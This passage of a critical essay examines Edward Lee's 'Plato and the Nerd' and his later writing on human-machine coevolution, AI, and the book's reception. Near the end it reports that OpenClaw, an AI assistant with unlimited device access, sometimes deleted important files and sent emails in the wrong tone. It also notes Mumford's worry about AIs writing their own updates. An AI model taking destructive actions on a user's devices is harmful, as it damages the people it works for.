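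The comparison is a good argument that people can't simply walk away from computers, but it shows little about who benefits. Humanity as a whole could flourish alongside its machines while many translators or programmers lost their livelihoods to them.

### Digital creationism

In May 2018 Lee gave a talk about the book in Sweden. The abstract, Mälardalen University's *Symbiosis or Annihilation* (2018), describes coevolution as Darwinian and says that human creativity "provides the random mutations". It also gives a moral reason for preferring invention to discovery: people can disclaim responsibility for facts they discover, but invention "cannot escape responsibility". These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because random mutations carry no moral responsibility.

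Over the next two years Lee developed the Darwinian idea. In a 2019 talk that egdaylight describes as a bridge between his two general books, he called it naive to think that sufficiently smart people can design anything. In the second book, *The Coevolution: The Entwined Futures of Humans and Machines* (2020), he rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that people design technology from the top down and deliberately decide every detail. In a short essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, also titled *The Coevolution*, Lee (2020) admits that he had long thought of his own software as "the progeny of my brain". He now compares that pride to a shopper's pride in a bag of groceries that the shopper carried home but that farmers, truckers and road builders did nearly all the work to provide.

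Lee explained on the podcast that programmers rarely start from scratch. They join pieces of code from public collections and forums with a few lines of their own, much as a virus can splice DNA from one bacterium into another. Most of the resulting programs end up unused in an archive. A few spread, and some become tools that shape how the next programmers think. Lee had by then given up the idea of purely random mutation, arguing that it was too slow to explain how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Gene exchange does spread resistance in many species, but his argument is too broad, since tuberculosis bacteria become resistant through mutation.

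Lee's essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2022) borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about the fishing boats of Brittany. Every boat is copied from another, and badly made ones sink before anyone copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may likewise have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

This view rules out the engineer as a lone author, but so did the layers in the 2017 book, because anyone who writes "total = price + tax" relies on thousands of earlier inventors. The engineer is still a creator, because joining existing pieces in a new way is creative and involves more judgment than a random mutation does. Unlike Alain's boatbuilders, engineers can use a model of a hull to calculate that a boat will capsize, and reject the design before anyone sails in it. Lee's own account of engineering, in which people build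 targets to fit a model, explains how deliberate design can do some of the selection that Alain left to the sea. Lee therefore exaggerates when he ends the essay by saying that people "never had control".

Responsibility is harder to preserve in Lee's account. In the 2022 essay, he blames Facebook's users as well as Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections, and even for the software that made the distortion possible, because the users would not pay for a different kind of network. Lee concludes that laws should influence how people use technology as well as how companies design it, and that governments can only "nudge" the process with incentives and penalties. But users and companies need not share the blame equally, because a company that can measure a feature's effects and switch it off has far more control than a teenager who uses it.

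### Lee on AI since 2022

Lee had to reconsider the difference between people and machines because of neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting a vast set of numbers. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (Lee, 2022) begins with the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people can manage only a little step-by-step reasoning. Lee argues that neural networks are more like the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. A computer runs a network one step at a time, but those steps don't explain why the network calls a picture a stop sign.

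He also argues that interaction teaches more than observation. His example is AlphaGo, which he says mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. That description fits a later version, AlphaGo Zero, because the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from records of human games. The later version was stronger, which supports Edward Lee's point about practice.

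The paper allows Lee to keep his belief that human thought is mostly not algorithmic while accepting that machines can now imitate much of it. But the network runs on an ordinary digital computer, and everything the network stores is a finite string of bits. Whether or not anyone calls the process an algorithm, this weakens the preface's prediction that the attempt to reproduce human cognitive functions would probably fail.

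After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Lee said much of this himself. In *Are We In Control?*, a textbook chapter reworked from his essay on control, Lee (2024) writes that image generators had shattered the presumption that AI could not be creative. "Perhaps the AIs have in fact achieved human-level intelligence", he adds, reasoning that human intelligence also relies on preconceptions and intuition. In a 2023 interview published in *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee* (Lee and Steffen, 2025), he says that some AIs already exceed human capabilities. For example, no person can match the breadth of ChatGPT's knowledge. He sees nothing new in this, because every useful tool exceeds its user in some way. He would like to rename AI "intelligence augmentation" and use it as a mental prosthesis.

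In the same interview, Lee reverses part of his 2017 position. He had argued for partnership on the grounds that people and computers are very different. He now finds the failings of language models "remarkably human-like", and because reasoning emerged in them from predicting the next piece of text, he suspects that the human brain may be a prediction engine too. If so, people and computers are more alike than he had thought, which somewhat weakens his original argument.

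In his slides for an April 2024 talk, Lee (2024), in *Certainty or Intelligence*, turns to what engineers should do with such machines. He argues that they can't have both certainty and intelligence, and uses Bayes' rule to show why:

p(S|O) = p(O|S) · p(S) / p(O)

Here S is a statement such as "The car will stay in the lane", O is an observation, and p(S|O) is the probability of S after the observation. If p(S) is already 1, then p(O|S) equals p(O) and p(S|O) is also 1, so someone who is certain of a statement can learn nothing further about it.

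The argument shows less than Lee's advice to "pick one" implies, because being certain of one thing doesn't stop anyone from learning about others. Lee's own proposal to limit what an AI can do depends on this, since the AI could go on learning within the limits. He compares them to the flight-envelope protection that stops pilots of some aircraft from making dangerous manoeuvres. Under his Kopetz Principle, however, a proof that the limits hold would give confidence only in a model.

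Lee's 2026 keynote abstract, on AISoLA's *Keynote Speakers* page, shifts the main difference between humans and machines from the mind to the body. He calls language models "astonishingly powerful" but says that robots have progressed much more slowly. Lee suspects that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world, whereas many people blame the slow progress on a shortage of training data. He suggests that even a robot may have to get on a bicycle to learn to ride one, which concedes that a robot could learn. He argues that observation captures only a small part of the information in the physical world, but riders face a similar limit, because noise affects their nerves just as it affects a spectator's eyes. A rider's advantage over a spectator is being able to try something and feel the result.

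Self-driving cars show that machines have become much better at handling the physical world since 2020, but still fail in unusual situations. Lee said in 2020 that the cars seemed stalled. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune, although California had just barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

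### The partnership in 2026

Software has been a much harder test of the claim of complementarity. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index measures substitution directly, since the agent does a whole job that a freelancer would otherwise do, but it doesn't measure how many clients have switched to agents. *What will be left for us to work on?*, by the leader of a Princeton team that studies how to evaluate agents, warns that the public tends to misread rising scores as a sign that agents are about to take everyone's jobs. Even so, freelancers face competition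 when their clients can get equally good work from a machine.

A result in theoretical computer science contradicts the older division of labour more sharply. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. They published a deterministic algorithm that finds the set of links with the smallest total weight connecting all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", which the three researchers then verified, simplified and clarified. In Lee's 2018 account human creativity supplied the mutations, whereas here AI supplied the new idea and people judged its merit.

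Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving a large program from one programming language to another, the sort of paradigm change that Lee expected human habits and limited brains to slow down. Bun is a set of tools for programmers, and it consisted of about 535,000 lines in the language Zig. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, translated it into Rust in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. The old program already showed what the new one had to do, so the project required less invention than the algorithm did. But if machines can adopt new paradigms on people's behalf, human limits slow such changes much less than they did when Lee described the problem in 2017.

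These cases show that machines can create as well as calculate. People still had work to do, since someone commissioned the freelance projects, three researchers checked the algorithm, and an engineer supervised the translation. This is still a partnership, and it resembles the "intelligence augmentation" Lee asked for in 2023. But it is more limited than the one the book described, because a person can direct and check work without contributing any of its main ideas.

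Checking may not remain a human speciality either. Stanford computer scientist David Dill, another keynote speaker listed for AISoLA 2026, says that coding agents can apply the full range of methods for proving programs correct much faster than a person can, although they don't yet work systematically or show good judgment. But someone must first define what "correct" means for a given program, which Dill considers one of the hardest parts of the job. Lee's argument about interpretation holds up best here, since a proof can't determine what a hospital wants its software to do.

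Coevolution could lead to any of these outcomes. Lee conceded on the podcast that people could become parasites on machines that no longer needed them, though he thought it unlikely. To explain how different kinds of partners can merge, he cited the theory that complex cells arose when one microbe swallowed another and kept it alive inside. The swallowed microbes became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it. Other researchers, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual*, draw on the same event to suggest that humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

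## How reviewers and readers received the book

Three computer scientists and engineers endorsed *Plato and the Nerd* when it came out, and Lee also printed their endorsements on the book's website. Janos Sztipanovits, an engineering professor at Vanderbilt University, praised its "deeply optimistic perspective" and said that Lee kept the book accessible throughout. Schahram Dustdar, a computer scientist at TU Wien in Vienna, called it "wise and witty". Thomas Henzinger, then president of the research institute IST Austria, wrote that books by top mathematicians, physicists and biologists fill the shelves of every decent bookshop, and that it was "high time" for computer scientists and engineers to join them.

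Publishers use endorsements to sell books, so they are unlikely to print critical ones. These three endorsements also came from people close to Lee's work. Henzinger had been his colleague at Berkeley, and Dustdar and Kopetz both taught at the university that gave Lee an honorary doctorate in 2022. None of the three discusses a particular argument, and Henzinger's reason for welcoming the book would apply to any good popular book by an engineer. Still, these senior people in the field publicly endorsed a book in which Lee accuses their colleagues of mistaking models for reality.

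### Daylight's question about bugs

Edgar Daylight, the historian of computing, welcomed the book in a 2017 blog post before he had read it. He had ordered a copy and had spent some months exchanging ideas with Lee, mostly about the Kopetz Principle. Daylight was glad to find another writer who separates models from reality, and he expected Lee's knowledge of physics to add precision to what Naur, Jackson and Parnas had said. He planned to examine specific sections of the book in a second post.

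Daylight had one technical reservation. Lee treats a C program as a model of the machine that runs it, while Daylight regards the program as an artefact in its own right, which people can model mathematically in several ways. In his view, a proof of correctness must therefore bridge two gaps, one between the mathematics and the program and another between the program and the chip.

Daylight's larger doubt was about the optimism that Sztipanovits had praised. Lee holds that progress depends more on people's ability to absorb new paradigms than on the physical limits of technology. Daylight suspects that even the most imaginative people can't make some systems. That day's Belgian newspapers had reported that thousands of pacemakers needed an urgent upgrade because of a security flaw, and he wrote that he would pay extra for one with no network connection. He wondered whether Lee thought anyone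 could ever know, "let alone convincingly demonstrate to others", that a piece of software has no bugs.

Daylight regards the absence of bugs as necessary but not sufficient for security, and so for human safety. He is right that it isn't sufficient, because even if a C program that guards a secret code has no bugs, an attacker who gets other code to run inside the same process can read the secret from memory. But "necessary" is too strong. A misspelt word on a doctor's screen is a bug that may endanger nobody, and engineers can contain a serious bug with a simple backup circuit that keeps a patient's heart beating at a fixed rate.

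What patients need is evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough, and even that is hard to get. Suppose such failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then

e^(−λt)

To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below λ, testers have to run the device without failure for about 3/λ hours. A device with a failure rate of λ would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long. A usual target for the most critical systems in airliners is one failure in a billion hours, which requires three billion hours of testing. That would take one device some 340,000 years, or ten thousand devices 34 years. Strictly speaking, every upgrade restarts the count, because it changes the program. The formula also doesn't account for hackers, who don't strike at random.

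Testing alone can't settle Daylight's question, and by the Kopetz Principle, neither can a proof. In response, Daylight would leave some things unconnected or unbuilt, while Lee tries to bring the hardware closer to the model, as with his PRET processors.

### Interviews and a student's notes

Lee promoted the book to a wider public that autumn. Second Home (2017), a company that runs shared workspaces, invited people to a "lively and provocative discussion" with him on 6 October. Luke Robert Mason interviewed him the same week for the series Virtual Futures, and in December Moira Gunn spoke with him about the book on the radio programme TechNation. These invitations show that people outside engineering found the subject interesting, but they aren't reviews of the book.

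The reader wannj worked through the book much more slowly, posting notes on it between October 2017 and February 2018. In the notes on the preface, wannj calls Lee "my professor" and admits starting the book partly out of respect for him. Wannj opens the notes on chapter 12 by thanking Lee for a "wonderful and inspiring book". A student's gratitude is weak evidence of a book's quality, but the notes are better evidence because wannj restated the arguments one at a time and sometimes saw where they fell short, as with the Turing test.

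### Ordinary readers

By March 2026, 73 people had rated the book on the reader-review site Goodreads, giving it an average of about 3.8 out of five. Seventeen gave it five stars, 32 gave it four, 17 gave it three, six gave it two and one gave it one. These people chose the book and then chose to rate it, so the average is weak evidence of what the "numerate humanists" Lee hoped to have as readers would think of it. The eight written reviews are more useful because they show what people took from the book.

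Abhiroop Sarkar (2021) called the book's diversity its "bane and boon". He admired how Lee shows that principles that people in a field take for universal truths are really a stack of models, shaped by the quirks of their creators. He also found the book too short for its range and thought some of the proofs would be too hard even for trained computer scientists. Manolya Atalay, a doctoral student working on cyber-physical systems, found the book difficult but "worth every second", and considered it mainly a sociology book. A philosophy graduate found parts of it too technical but very well written.

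The harshest review came from a reader named Paul, who wrote in 2018 that the book "is made of digressions" and that he could find no central claim. He asked why Lee had included the OSI model, a standard scheme that divides computer networking into seven layers, when anyone can look it up on Wikipedia. The model illustrates what Lee means by models built on models, because each layer hides the one below, but Paul finished the book without seeing the connection. Sarkar, who liked the book, also warned that its frequent digressions could frustrate people.

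Jay French, who has a degree in computer engineering, listened to the audiobook and decided to avoid any others with college-level mathematics. He suggested that listeners follow along in a printed copy so they could see the formulas. The publisher had anticipated this problem and supplied a companion document with the figures and formulas, but it is little help to someone who is driving. The document includes a table of fractions with arrows running through it and a computer file that describes a pyramid by listing the corners of its triangles.

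French took Lee's main point to be that computers measure the world at intervals and miss whatever happens in between, and added that he had known this already. Lee's argument is less obvious, because the loss that matters to him comes from the noise in each measurement. Measuring at intervals need not lose anything. If a signal contains no frequency above a certain limit, measurements taken at more than twice that frequency determine it completely. A compact disc stores 44,100 measurements a second for each channel, enough for every pitch that people can hear.

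Another engineer-minded reader misunderstood the book more seriously. In January 2018 this reader posted a long, admiring review that ends by praising Lee's "accessible explanations". The review attributes to Lee the view that engineering is applied science, so that scientific breakthroughs should come first, and it presents Bekenstein's limit on information as the basis for his supposed insistence on finite sets. Lee argues nearly the opposite on both points. He presents engineering as creative work in its own right, and he brings up Bekenstein's limit to deny that it makes nature digital. Since an admirer with technical knowledge reversed two of Lee's central claims, the complaints about density deserve some weight and Sztipanovits's remark about accessibility deserves less.

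Several readers treated the book as a contribution to the debate about AI, although most of it is about other subjects. One of them began an August 2018 review with Elon Musk's warning that AI is "our biggest existential threat" and said that Lee disagrees. The reviewer took Lee's view to be that people are creative, machines process data quickly, and nobody is likely to rebuild a human mind in a machine. But the last point does not answer Musk, because a machine, like a virus, could be dangerous without resembling a human mind.

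The Korean blogger Haebom, in *Recommended book ‘Plato and the Nerd’*, likewise describes the partnership as one between humans and AI. Haebom had read the book in 2019, returned to it because of a recommendation on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and found that it had no Korean translation. Luc de Brabandere, who calls himself a corporate philosopher, included it in a list of five favourites about technology and thinking. He picks out two of Lee's claims, that computers can't do everything and that their power comes from working with people. He also uses the list to advertise his own book on a similar theme. Both he and Haebom identify the central idea that Paul missed, but neither tests it.

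### Use by other researchers

In February 2026 Paul Borrill, of the company DÆDÆLUS, called the book the "intellectual catalyst" for much of his work on distributed computing, in which separate machines cooperate by exchanging messages. He argues in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* that the field's famous impossibility results are facts about a way of modelling communication, not about nature.

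One of these results is the Two Generals Problem. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and consider the version that needs the fewest messages to arrive. The sender of the last message can't know whether it got through, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if it never arrives. So the last message was unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan needed the fewest messages. Adding confirmations doesn't help, because the same reasoning applies to the last confirmation.

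Borrill accepts the proof but rejects its reliance on one-way messages. He would replace them with two-way exchanges that either finish for both parties or don't happen at all. If such exchanges were the basic unit of communication, no message could be lost and the generals' regress would never begin.

Borrill takes from Lee the general lesson that models are human constructions and not mirrors of nature, but his argument doesn't depend on Lee's book, which he mentions only in the acknowledgements. He builds the argument on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of a category mistake, which Ryle illustrated with a visitor to Oxford who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Borrill also uses the physicist Robert Spekkens's distinction between a description of reality and a description of what an observer knows.

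Lee's own principle exposes the weakest step in Borrill's argument. "Finishes for both or for neither" is a property of Borrill's model, and an engineer still has to build a link that has it. Because signals take time to travel along a cable, a break at the wrong moment may leave the exchange complete at one end but not the other, which is the two generals' problem again. Borrill has a commercial reason to think otherwise, since his company is developing Open Atomic Ethernet, a network technology based on such exchanges.

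Borrill's argument about the CAP theorem has a similar problem. Under the theorem, a system whose network splits must either let its copies of the data disagree or refuse some requests. Borrill says that an exchange across the split doesn't take place, so the copies continue to agree. But a customer whose withdrawal needs both halves of the bank's network will still have to wait, so the system is refusing a request, as the theorem predicts. He is more convincing when he says that the theorems hold only under certain conditions. Researchers have known since the 1980s, for example, that machines can reach agreement despite some failures if messages eventually arrive within a bounded time.

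The mathematician David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, relies more directly on Lee's ideas, though he names only *The Coevolution* and includes *Plato and the Nerd* in a general reference to Lee's "books". He takes Lee's fundamental point to be that people now depend on machines so completely that losing them would bring back the Dark Ages. Mumford compares this dependence to cows' reliance on the bacteria that digest cellulose for them, whereas Lee compared it to people's reliance on their gut bacteria.

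Mumford then applies the idea to OpenClaw, an AI assistant that needs unlimited access to its user's devices. It sometimes deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone, so cautious enthusiasts bought a second laptop to run it on. He calls OpenClaw a mutation that will probably go extinct, while people and better assistants continue to adapt to each other.

Mumford does not share Lee's 2017 view of the mind. Following the vision scientist David Marr, he has long believed that brains and computers face the same problems and can solve them by the same computations, whether in tissue or silicon. Coevolution evidently appeals even to people who reject Lee's claim that humans and machines differ in kind. Mumford is also less confident than Lee about where it leads. He expects AIs to join human programmers in writing the AIs' updates, which would leave Lee's midwives with less to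 do. He finds this step "quite scary" and compares it to Lamarckian evolution, in which creatures pass on the improvements they make to themselves.
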